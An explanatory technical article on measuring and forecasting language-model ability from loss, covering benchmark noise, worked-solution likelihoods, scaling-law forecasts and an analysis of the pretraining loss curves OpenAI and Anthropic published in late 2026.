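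The developers needed two suites because small models score at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while large ones can approach the maximum score that errors in a benchmark's answers allow. To find where each score was useful, they tested 25 small models from an earlier series and 70 public models. Training these models took between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

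They also grouped the benchmarks, because a change to the training data usually targets an ability such as coding, not a single test. They used 23,000 scores from the public models to group benchmarks that ranked the models similarly, then moved a few by hand so that each group used one format. For noisy benchmarks, they added questions, left the benchmark out of the group average or dropped it entirely.

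The finished 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.5% on GSM8K and 49.1% on HumanEval, well within the range where accuracy can distinguish models. But it scored only 1.4% on a set of LeetCode programming problems, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 2.0%. Although a fixed limit on model size is convenient, some tasks remain too hard for accuracy to be useful even for models far above it.

The October 2026 study *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* examined the best batch size for models that train many times on the same documents. Its main measure was loss on held-out web text, and it used BPB as a check. HellaSwag BPB and average BPB on eight benchmarks gave smoother curves than accuracy did. Across three model sizes, five of the six BPB curves were best at a batch size of about 64 sequences, as was loss.

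BPB and accuracy disagreed in a later comparison in the same study, which included DiLoCo, a method in which several copies of a model train separately and regularly combine their changes. After 5,722 training steps, the results were:

| Training method | Loss on web text | HellaSwag BPB | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 512 sequences per batch | 3.091 | 0.898 | 40.7% |
| Ordinary, 1,024 sequences per batch | 3.122 | 0.904 | 43.2% |
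| DiLoCo, 1,024 sequences per batch | 3.128 | 0.903 | 45.8% |

The model with the best loss and BPB had the lowest accuracy. With about 10,000 questions, gaps of 2.5 and 5.1 points are too large to be sampling error. The DiLoCo figures are somewhat optimistic, because the study tried four configurations and reported the best result on each measure, but the same mismatch appears between the two ordinary runs. HellaSwag accuracy also depends on the wrong endings, so a developer who looked only at BPB would have missed the difference.

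### Scoring worked solutions

A short answer such as "iron" gives the evaluator only one or two tokens to score per question. On reasoning tasks, the evaluator can instead measure how well a model predicts a complete worked solution. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, proposed a version called rBridge, which uses solutions written by a much stronger model.

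They argued that small models give useful likelihoods only on text similar to their training data. Benchmark answers are often unlike ordinary text because they are very short or contain unusual formatting. A stronger model's written reasoning is more like the long passages in pretraining data. Across five benchmarks, a 1-billion-parameter model's average loss was about 75% lower on the stronger model's solutions than on the benchmarks' own answers.

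rBridge also gives more weight to some tokens than to others:

weighted loss of a token = −ln p(token, small model) × weight

The weight is the probability that the stronger model assigned to the same text when writing the solution, rescaled so that weights range from 0 to 1. The two models may have different tokenizers, so rBridge gives each letter the probability of the stronger model's token that contains it, then averages over the letters in each of the small model's tokens. For example, if the stronger model wrote "mod" with probability 0.9 and "ulo" with probability 1.0, the small model's single token "modulo" would have a weight of 0.95 before rescaling. The idea is that the stronger model is more confident about essential steps than about layout and style.

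Koh and colleagues first tested rBridge on the DataDecide corpora, using models with 4 to 98 million parameters to predict the accuracy of models with about 1 billion on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. rBridge's decision accuracy reached 80.8%. The five other scores they tried, including correct and total probability, needed between 100 and 733 times as much compute to match a given level of decision accuracy. The result covers only two fairly easy benchmarks, because the target models' scores on harder ones were too noisy.

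In another test, they followed a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model as both trained on up to 3.75 trillion tokens of the same data. They measured how well scores on the small model predicted the large model's accuracy at the same number of tokens. The averages over six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU Pro and HumanEval, were:

| Score for the small model | R² with the large model's accuracy | Average error on checkpoints left out of the fit |
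|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 3.7 points |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.49 | 5.2 points |
| Loss on worked solutions, all tokens equal | 0.87 | 1.5 points |
| rBridge | 0.87 | 1.4 points |

Almost all the improvement came from using worked solutions, and very little from the weights. A developer could therefore leave out the weights and use solutions from any source, including people and models whose probabilities aren't available.

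The high R² values don't prove that the small model's score reflects reasoning ability. Both models improve with training, so any quantity that changes steadily over the run would correlate with the large model's accuracy. Even the number of training tokens might predict that accuracy well, and would make a useful baseline.

Loss on the benchmark's own answers did especially badly on ARC-Challenge, with an R² of only 0.17. Yet in Heineman and colleagues' tests, BPB on the same benchmark ranked corpora with 95% decision accuracy. The results are compatible because the first concerns one model's progress on fixed data and the second differences between corpora, so a developer should check a score on the kind of decision it will be used for.

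Koh and colleagues also reused the fitted curves on a second corpus, predicting a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from a 1-billion-parameter model. On all five benchmarks, rBridge correctly predicted which of the two corpora would lead to higher accuracy. Four of the accuracy forecasts were within 1.5 points of the actual score, but the forecast for CommonsenseQA was 54.3% and the actual score was 44.6%. Changing the corpus can move models onto a different curve, so forecasts for other corpora may have larger errors.

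### Combining 80 scores

Loss isn't the only thing an evaluator can measure on a worked solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses ten measurements at each token. They include the loss, the rank of the actual next token among the model's predictions, whether that token is among the model's top five, and how widely the model spreads its probability. The researchers averaged each measurement in eight ways, for example with more weight on rare tokens or on tokens about which the model was uncertain. This gives 80 scores:

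score = Σ (weight × measurement) / Σ weight

Suppose a line of a solution has five tokens, four common words and a number, and the model's top prediction is right for every token except the number. With equal weights, the model scores 80%. If the number has a weight of 1 and each common word has a weight of 0.2, the score is 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%. One pass over the text is enough to compute all 80 scores, and the model doesn't have to write anything.

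The researchers used these scores to rank 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The six benchmarks included competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Three strong open models wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those with wrong answers. They then looked for a combination of scores that ranked the models in the same order as their benchmark accuracy did.

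To find the combination, they gave each score a weight and adjusted the weights using pairs of models with known benchmark results, so that the more accurate model in each pair had the higher total as often as possible. The combination is therefore fitted to benchmark results, unlike an ordinary loss.

They tested it by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest. They held out two of the six benchmarks, fitted the weights on the other four and measured how well the result ranked the models on the held-out pair. They repeated this for all 15 possible pairs. Each fit used a random 60% of the models, and the researchers repeated the sampling 20 times. The average rank correlations on the held-out benchmarks were:

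| Basis for the ranking | Fitted to other benchmarks' results? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| rBridge | No | 0.33 |
| Loss on web text | No | 0.36 |
| Best single score of the 80 | Yes | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three scores | Yes | 0.78 |
| Weighted combination of all 80 | Yes | 0.81 |

The increase from 0.36 to 0.81 is large, but it comes partly from the known benchmark results. The 0.33 for rBridge shows that likelihood on worked solutions isn't enough by itself to rank such varied models. This doesn't contradict Koh and colleagues' results, which concern small base models used to predict larger ones. Finished reasoning models from different families also differ in writing style, which affects how well they predict someone else's solution.

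The cross-validation tests how well the method works on new benchmarks better than it tests how well it works on new models. The researchers fitted the weights on about 11 of the 18 models but calculated the correlation over all 18. Of the 153 pairs of models in each ranking, about 55 contain two models used for fitting, and only about 21 contain two that were not. The benchmarks also overlap in content. For example, AIME and HMMT are both mathematics competitions, and when one is held out, the other is usually among the four used for fitting. With 80 weights and only about 11 models, the method may partly learn which models are generally strong.

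A developer could check this by testing the combination only on models left out of the fit. For models with known results, the developer could also compare the combination's ranking with a ranking by average accuracy on the four other benchmarks. If the simpler ranking did as well, the worked solutions would be useful mainly for models without any benchmark results.

The same paper also used the scores individually, without fitting a combination, to choose among the DataDecide corpora. The best score was the share of tokens that were among the model's top five predictions, with more weight on common tokens. With models of only 4 million parameters, which used about 0.001% of the target compute, it ranked more than 85% of pairs of corpora correctly. Ranking by the small models' benchmark accuracy took about 10,000 times as much compute to match that result.

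This result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of 80 scores using the same 25 corpora they used to report its performance. The best score also depended on the task. For ranking reasoning models, the single score selected most often gave more weight to rare tokens rather than common ones. A developer with new corpora therefore can't assume the same score will work best, and should choose a score using some of the corpora and test it on the others.

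The researchers used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining to forecast its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. They chose a score for each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks without using the later results. Forecasts from these scores had a typical error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for loss on web text and 5.5 for the number of steps. The scores gave the best forecast on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU, while loss was best on three and the number of steps on two. All the results come from a single training run.

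## Forecasting a larger model's accuracy from its loss

A developer can forecast a large model's accuracy from its own early checkpoints, but forecasting it before paying for the training run requires smaller models. The smaller models' accuracy is often near chance while their loss on the correct answers still improves, so the standard method predicts the large model's loss and then converts it into accuracy.

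### The two steps

The developer trains models of several sizes, measures their gold-answer BPB on the benchmark, and fits a power law:

L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, A and α are fitted constants. E is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. Two models with equal compute can have different losses if one is smaller and trained for longer. To allow for this, the developer can use the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D instead:

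L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

An S-shaped curve then converts loss into accuracy:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(k × (L − L₀)))

Accuracy is near b, usually chance level, when a model's loss is very high, and approaches a + b as the loss becomes very low. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between these two levels, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls.

Suppose the fits for a four-option benchmark are L = 0.4 + 1 / C^0.15, with C in multiples of the smallest run's compute, and accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(8 × (L − 0.8))). Then:

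| Compute | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 26% |
| 4.4 | 1.2 | 28% |
| 30 | 1.0 | 38% |
| 450 | 0.8 | 63% |
| 46,000 | 0.6 | 87% |

The loss falls by 0.2 from each row to the next. The first reduction adds about 2 points of accuracy, which is too little for a small test to detect, and the third adds 25, which looks like a sudden jump. Each reduction also requires a larger multiple of compute than the one before, from 4.4 times for the first to about 100 times for the last.

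### How small errors in loss grow

The curve is steepest at L₀, where accuracy changes by a × k / 4 per unit of loss. In the example, that is 1.5 percentage points for every 0.01 of loss. If the forecast loss is 0.80 but could be wrong by 0.05 either way, the accuracy could be from 55% to 70%. The same error at a loss of 1.4 would change the forecast by less than half a percentage point.

Such errors often come from misestimating the floor E, because small models' losses are too far above it to determine its value. The formula L = 0.5 + 0.9 / C^0.1726 matches the losses of the three smallest models in the table to within 0.004. For the largest model, it gives a loss of 0.64 instead of 0.60, and an accuracy of 84% instead of 87%.

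Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted loss curves to independent samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. When they extrapolated a comparison of two positions for normalisation layers, the newer design eventually fell behind if each design had its own floor, but stayed ahead if both shared one.

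The S-shaped curve is also hard to fit from weak models. Suppose the developer knows that accuracy runs from 25% to 100% and has only the models with losses of 1.2 and 1.0. If the weaker model scores one percentage point too high, which is less than the sampling error on ARC-Challenge, the curve through the two scores predicts an accuracy of 80% instead of 87% at a loss of 0.6.

### Model ladders

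Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and, for each size, four amounts of data from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The ladder took less than 1% of the two large models' combined compute. The 7-billion-parameter model used about 80 times the compute of the largest ladder run, and the 13-billion-parameter model about 200 times.

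For the power law, they averaged each small model's loss over its last five checkpoints to reduce noise. They fitted the S-shaped curve to about 1,400 checkpoints, plus an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the curve reasonable where they had no data from the small models. The table shows the errors on eight benchmarks with cloze scoring. The slopes are taken from the published curves and show the change in accuracy per 0.01 of loss at the steepest point.

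| Benchmark | Error in loss, 7B | Steepest slope | Error in accuracy, 7B | Error in accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| SocialIQA | 4.3% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 0.9 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 0.7 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
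| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 1.2 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points. HellaSwag has the steepest curve, but its accuracy forecast was good because the loss forecast was almost exact. CommonsenseQA has the shallowest curve, so a large error in its loss forecast had much less effect on its accuracy forecast.

On ARC-Easy, the fitted formula's floor, the lowest loss it can predict for a model of any size, was too high at 0.56. The formula predicts a loss of about 0.61 for the 7-billion-parameter model. That prediction was 13.3% too high, so the actual loss was about 0.53, which is below the floor.

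Bhagia and colleagues also tried two other losses for the middle step. Using loss on C4 web text reduced the error in forecasting the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 10.4 points to 0.9, but raised it on HellaSwag from 1.2 to 3.7. A loss that takes the wrong options into account predicted accuracy better once it was known, but it varied too little between models. On PIQA, accuracy rises from chance to 83% as this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.65. Forecasts of MMLU accuracy from this loss were wrong by 9 and 10 points.

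The same ladder also forecast the accuracy of a model with 32 billion parameters, using 0.45% of that model's compute. Errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA. The ladder could not forecast accuracy under letter scoring because the small models scored at chance. Forecasting MMLU letter scores to within half a point required checkpoints from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's own training and the first quarter of the 32-billion-parameter model's.

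### The Llama 3 forecast

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a much longer extrapolation. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs) and used them to forecast the ARC-Challenge accuracy of a 405-billion-parameter model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 3,800 times the compute used for any of the small models. The forecast was only slightly too low.

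To fit the S-shaped curve, the developers added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs, so they could measure more of the curve's rise instead of extrapolating it. Adding them assumed that models with a different tokenizer and different training data lie on the same curve, which is often false. The report shows the forecast only for ARC-Challenge. Very strong models score near the top of that benchmark, where the curve flattens and errors in loss affect the predicted accuracy less, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works on benchmarks where the large model would land on the steep part.

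### Tasks without a usable trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) argue in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that successes like these are not typical. They plotted accuracy against loss on general text for the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. Accuracy improved smoothly enough to follow the expected formula on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, as loss improved, accuracy fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

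Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse a comparison between models. At the same loss on C4 text, models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, but at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so models trained on it predict code badly even when they answer English questions well.

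The relationship between loss and accuracy also depended on details of the task. CommonsenseQA accuracy rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean curve in DataDecide, which used more answer options. BoolQ accuracy showed no trend in DataDecide because the models Lourie and colleagues examined from it covered too narrow a range of losses.

The 39% depends on the list of tasks and the method. Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over only 17 of the 46 tasks. The figure also describes forecasts from general loss, so it doesn't show how often forecasts from the loss on a task's own answers would fail. An S-shaped curve might fit some of the tasks where accuracy jumped, but results from small models that haven't reached the jump can't show where it will occur.

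### Skipping the loss

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reply that accuracy is predictable, and that going through the loss makes forecasts worse because errors from the two steps compound. They fit accuracy directly to compute. For multiple-choice tasks they first rescale it so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1:

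Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

−ln Q = A / C^α

Suppose α is 0.2 and a model scores 40% on a four-option test, so Q is 0.2. Each tenfold increase in compute divides −ln Q by 1.58, so the forecast accuracy is 52% with 10 times the compute, 65% with 100 times and 75% with 1,000 times.

Their models had up to 17 billion parameters, and for this test each was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used it to predict the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 points across 12 benchmarks and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. When the researchers compared methods, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

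Krajewski and colleagues' comparison is good evidence for the direct formula over short extrapolations, but weaker evidence against the two-step method. Bhagia and colleagues used the two-step method to extrapolate at least ten times as far, with an average error of about 4 points, though on different benchmarks. The two-step curves in Krajewski and colleagues' comparison also fitted the smaller runs less well on average, so a better-fitting version might have predicted the larger runs more accurately.

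Bhagia and colleagues had also tried predicting accuracy in one step, with average errors above 30 points. But they fitted seven constants to 16 models, whereas the direct formula has two constants and Krajewski and colleagues had many more runs. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so a developer whose small models are all at chance can't use the direct formula.

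### Tests from 2026

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applies the two-step method, building on the Llama 3 approach, to a model that grows from 5 to 7.4 billion parameters during training. At 8 times the largest compute used in the fit, the model's loss on the answers and its score on CORE, a broad set of tasks, both matched the predicted curves.

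Hu and colleagues measured how much error comes from the second step, predicting accuracy from loss. They used each model's true loss, so the first step, forecasting the loss, could add no error. An S-shaped curve's accuracy forecasts on 66 tasks were still wrong by 3.6 points on average. The error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of familiar ones. Part of the reason may be that they fitted one curve per task to models trained on 24 corpora, which probably need separate curves.

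Replacing the S-shaped curve with a neural network trained on thousands of accuracy curves reduced the average error to 2.0 points. But the network was also given the accuracies from the first 20% of each run, which the S-shaped curve didn't use. A version of the network that received no losses at all still beat the S-shaped curve on nine of ten standard benchmarks. Much of the gain therefore came from the run's early scores, which aren't available before the run starts.

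*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes another weakness of the second step, which is that the fitted curve depends on the fitting procedure's starting values and settings. The paper replaces the two steps with a model from educational testing.

For tasks on which small models score near zero, van Adrichem and colleagues extended their work on hints to forecasting. They fitted one curve to accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help, then set the help to zero:

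accuracy = the larger of F and b + a / (1 + exp(−(β₁ log C + β₂ H + β₃)))

H is the amount of help and F is the lowest accuracy the curve can give. A stronger model that could see the solution gave the hints by influencing each token the small model wrote. Fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, the curve forecast the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when fitted to models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs.

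When small models score near zero, an ordinary curve fitted to their scores can also predict far too high an accuracy for a larger model. For one family of Qwen models, a curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. Averaging the forecasts made using two simpler kinds of hint, which put parts of the solution in the prompt, reduced the error to 3 percentage points.

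### What a forecast should state

The developer should report how far the forecast extrapolates. The target model's compute was up to 6.7 times that of the largest fitted run for Krajewski and colleagues and 3,800 times for Llama 3, so their errors aren't directly comparable. For a two-step forecast, the developer should also say whether any model used to fit the S-shaped curve had a loss as low as the one predicted for the target. If none did, both steps extrapolate.

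A curve that fits the small models closely can still give a poor forecast. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, the curve from web-text loss to HellaSwag accuracy for Olmo 3 7B had an R² above 0.9 on the early checkpoints but missed the final score by 9 points. A developer can get a more realistic estimate of the error by leaving the largest affordable run out of the fit and forecasting its accuracy, if possible with a gap in scale similar to that of the real forecast. The developer can then report a range instead of a single number. Hu and colleagues checked their ranges against results left out of the fit, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%.

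The standard deviation of ARC-Challenge accuracy across the last checkpoints of the largest ladder model was only 0.4 points, so noise of that size can't explain a 10-point forecasting error. Bhagia and colleagues found that benchmarks whose loss varied more between checkpoints had larger errors in the second step. The correlation was 0.82 across ten benchmarks, but it falls to about 0.33 without WinoGrande. Noise in the small runs also matters. Van Adrichem and colleagues' average forecasting error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when they used one seed per compute budget instead of several.

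For a forecast to hold, the small and large models need the same training mixture, question format and text for measuring loss. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, their formula still fitted eight general benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. The mixture can also change during a run. Bhagia and colleagues tested their forecasts on the OLMo 2 models before the final stage of pretraining, which used different data. Meta's developers found that adding the GSM8K and MATH training questions at the end of pretraining improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's GSM8K score by 24%, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. A forecast based on small models that had such a final stage could therefore predict a gain that the large model won't get.

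## Judging the loss curves that AI companies publish

Until November 2026, outsiders could check the link between loss and ability only on open models, because the leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI then published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Both were contributing to a debate about slowing AI development, in which limits on development might be defined in terms of perplexity.

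### What OpenAI published and proposed

The first figures come from a 22 November post by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and give each base model's loss on OpenAI code kept out of training. The values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other values appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply.

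| Model | Loss of its base model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37% for the correct next token, and a loss of 0.761 to 47%.

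Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (full passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

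Pachocki's main reason is that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction of text, no matter how much of the development work AI does. 机器之心 lists further reasons. A single number covers many abilities and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmark scores do. It can be an early sign of abilities that nobody tests for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring risks of its own.

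The post links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 to expected "further transformative capabilities", though Pachocki doesn't know what they will be. These values are weak evidence for thresholds because the mathematical results also depended on training after pretraining, and because a value of 0.76 applies only to one text and tokenizer, as does the threshold Du and colleagues found. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

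Pachocki acknowledges some of the difficulties, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four from the post: companies' figures are hard to compare, the loss doesn't correspond to any test that developers could act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows its floor. The floor affects how large an improvement looks. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code removed about half of the avoidable loss if no model could get below 0.6, but only a quarter if the floor is 0.3.

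### Did progress become seven times faster?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined the same figures two days later. They fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's estimate as a range of about 4 to 10 times.

The fit sensibly leaves out the unreleased model. OpenAI's chart dates that model by when it was evaluated, but dates the others by when they were released, often months after pretraining ended. Including the unreleased model would therefore make the recent decline look steeper than it is.

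The second line still covers only nine months and a few models, and the date of the bend was also fitted to the data. The points aren't all independent. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, probably because they share a base model. These problems make the figure of 7.1 uncertain, but they don't remove the bend. As Mowshowitz notes, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within a year, with a loss about 0.15 lower than GPT-4's.

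Scaling laws also don't predict an acceleration. If compute grows by the same factor every year, a power law gives a smaller reduction in loss each year. Something else must have changed, either in how OpenAI trains its models or in the measurement.

One explanation is that delayed progress arrived all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and then used its spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. gw calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true.

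The two readings lead to different forecasts. Loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the recent fall was mostly catching up, progress might return to roughly that rate, and released models would take about 18 months to get from 0.761 to 0.70. At 0.156 a year, they would take five months. The unreleased model's loss of 0.732 means the fall hadn't ended by November, but that fits both readings, since gw also expects several larger runs.

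Anthropic's figures provide a further test. If a cause common to the whole industry produced the acceleration, such as AI doing more of the research, Anthropic's curve should bend too. 机器之心 gives these values, along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
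| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September or November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
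| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean the models are better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The ratio of a company's recent rate of decline to its earlier rate has no units, so it can be compared across companies.

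机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026, but the losses of the named models give little support for this. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by a total of 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. The second drop is about 0.031 a year if Fable 5.2 came out in September, as 机器之心 reports, or 0.022 a year if measured to 9 November, the date of Anthropic's announcement. The unreleased models improved faster, by 0.013 in three months, which is about two and a half times the rate up to Mythos Preview, but this estimate rests on only three points. None of these rates is close to seven times the rate up to Mythos Preview, which suggests that much of OpenAI's acceleration had causes specific to OpenAI, as gw's account implies.

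OpenAI could settle more of this by publishing other figures. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Each possible cause calls for different data:

| Possible cause of the fall | Figures that would test it |
|---|---|
| Delayed progress arrived at once | Dates on which each pretraining run ended, and the losses of the next few models |
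| Larger training runs | Training compute for each base model |
| Better methods or data | Losses of small models trained with each year's recipe at equal compute |
| More code in the training data | Losses on web pages, books and other companies' code |
| A change of tokenizer | Bits per byte for every model |

### Could the test text explain the fall?

If OpenAI didn't correct its curve for the new tokenizer that came with GPT-4o, the curve probably understates early progress. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the test code into 3% fewer tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.877 per old token, an improvement of 0.033 over GPT-4 instead of 0.006. This correction would make the early decline steeper and the later acceleration less dramatic.

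A new tokenizer is much less likely to explain the 2026 drop in loss. To lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 without the model predicting code any better, the tokenizer would have to split the same code into 19% more tokens. Developers usually change tokenizers to get fewer tokens.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. If it contains 500 files, and the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across files, the average difference has a standard error of 0.0045 nats. The gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 could then easily be noise, but the gap of 0.141 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra is about 30 standard errors, too large to be explained by the size of the test set.

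Measuring loss on code is a more serious problem. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train with more focus on code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov tested this on open models by measuring perplexity on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, each a mix of three datasets. The three perplexities correlated strongly.

That result makes the objection less worrying but doesn't fully answer it. Perplexities on the individual datasets didn't always agree as closely as those on the mixes did, and one company's codebase is more like an individual dataset than a mix. OpenAI's newer models may also have trained on more of the company's own code, which would make the held-out files easier to predict. Measuring the same 13 models' loss on recent public text would test for that, but using open models from other companies would not.

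### Why reinforcement learning raises ability at the same loss

OpenAI's curve was nearly flat in 2024 and early 2025, but its models were improving quickly. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Loss of its base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
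| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss barely changed but the index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same two scores and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

A base model's published loss can't reflect the effects of later reinforcement learning, because developers measure it when pretraining ends. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many problems, a program or another model scores its attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

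Even measuring the loss again afterwards might reveal little. Suppose a correct worked solution has 500 tokens, and success depends only on the token where the model chooses its approach. If training raises the probability of the right approach from 10% to 90%, the model solves nine times as many problems. The loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11 nats, but the average loss per token over the whole solution falls by only 0.004 nats.

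Reasoning models also gain from writing out intermediate steps before answering. Pachocki notes that this doesn't reduce perplexity. In a perplexity test, the model has to give each next token a probability without writing out any steps first.

Part of the 22 points may therefore come from longer reasoning rather than reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that several changes came within the same few months: more computing when answering, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. Three of its four measures of capability accelerated at about that time. The fourth used a test that allows only five attempts and no external tools. It showed no acceleration, possibly because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of setting.

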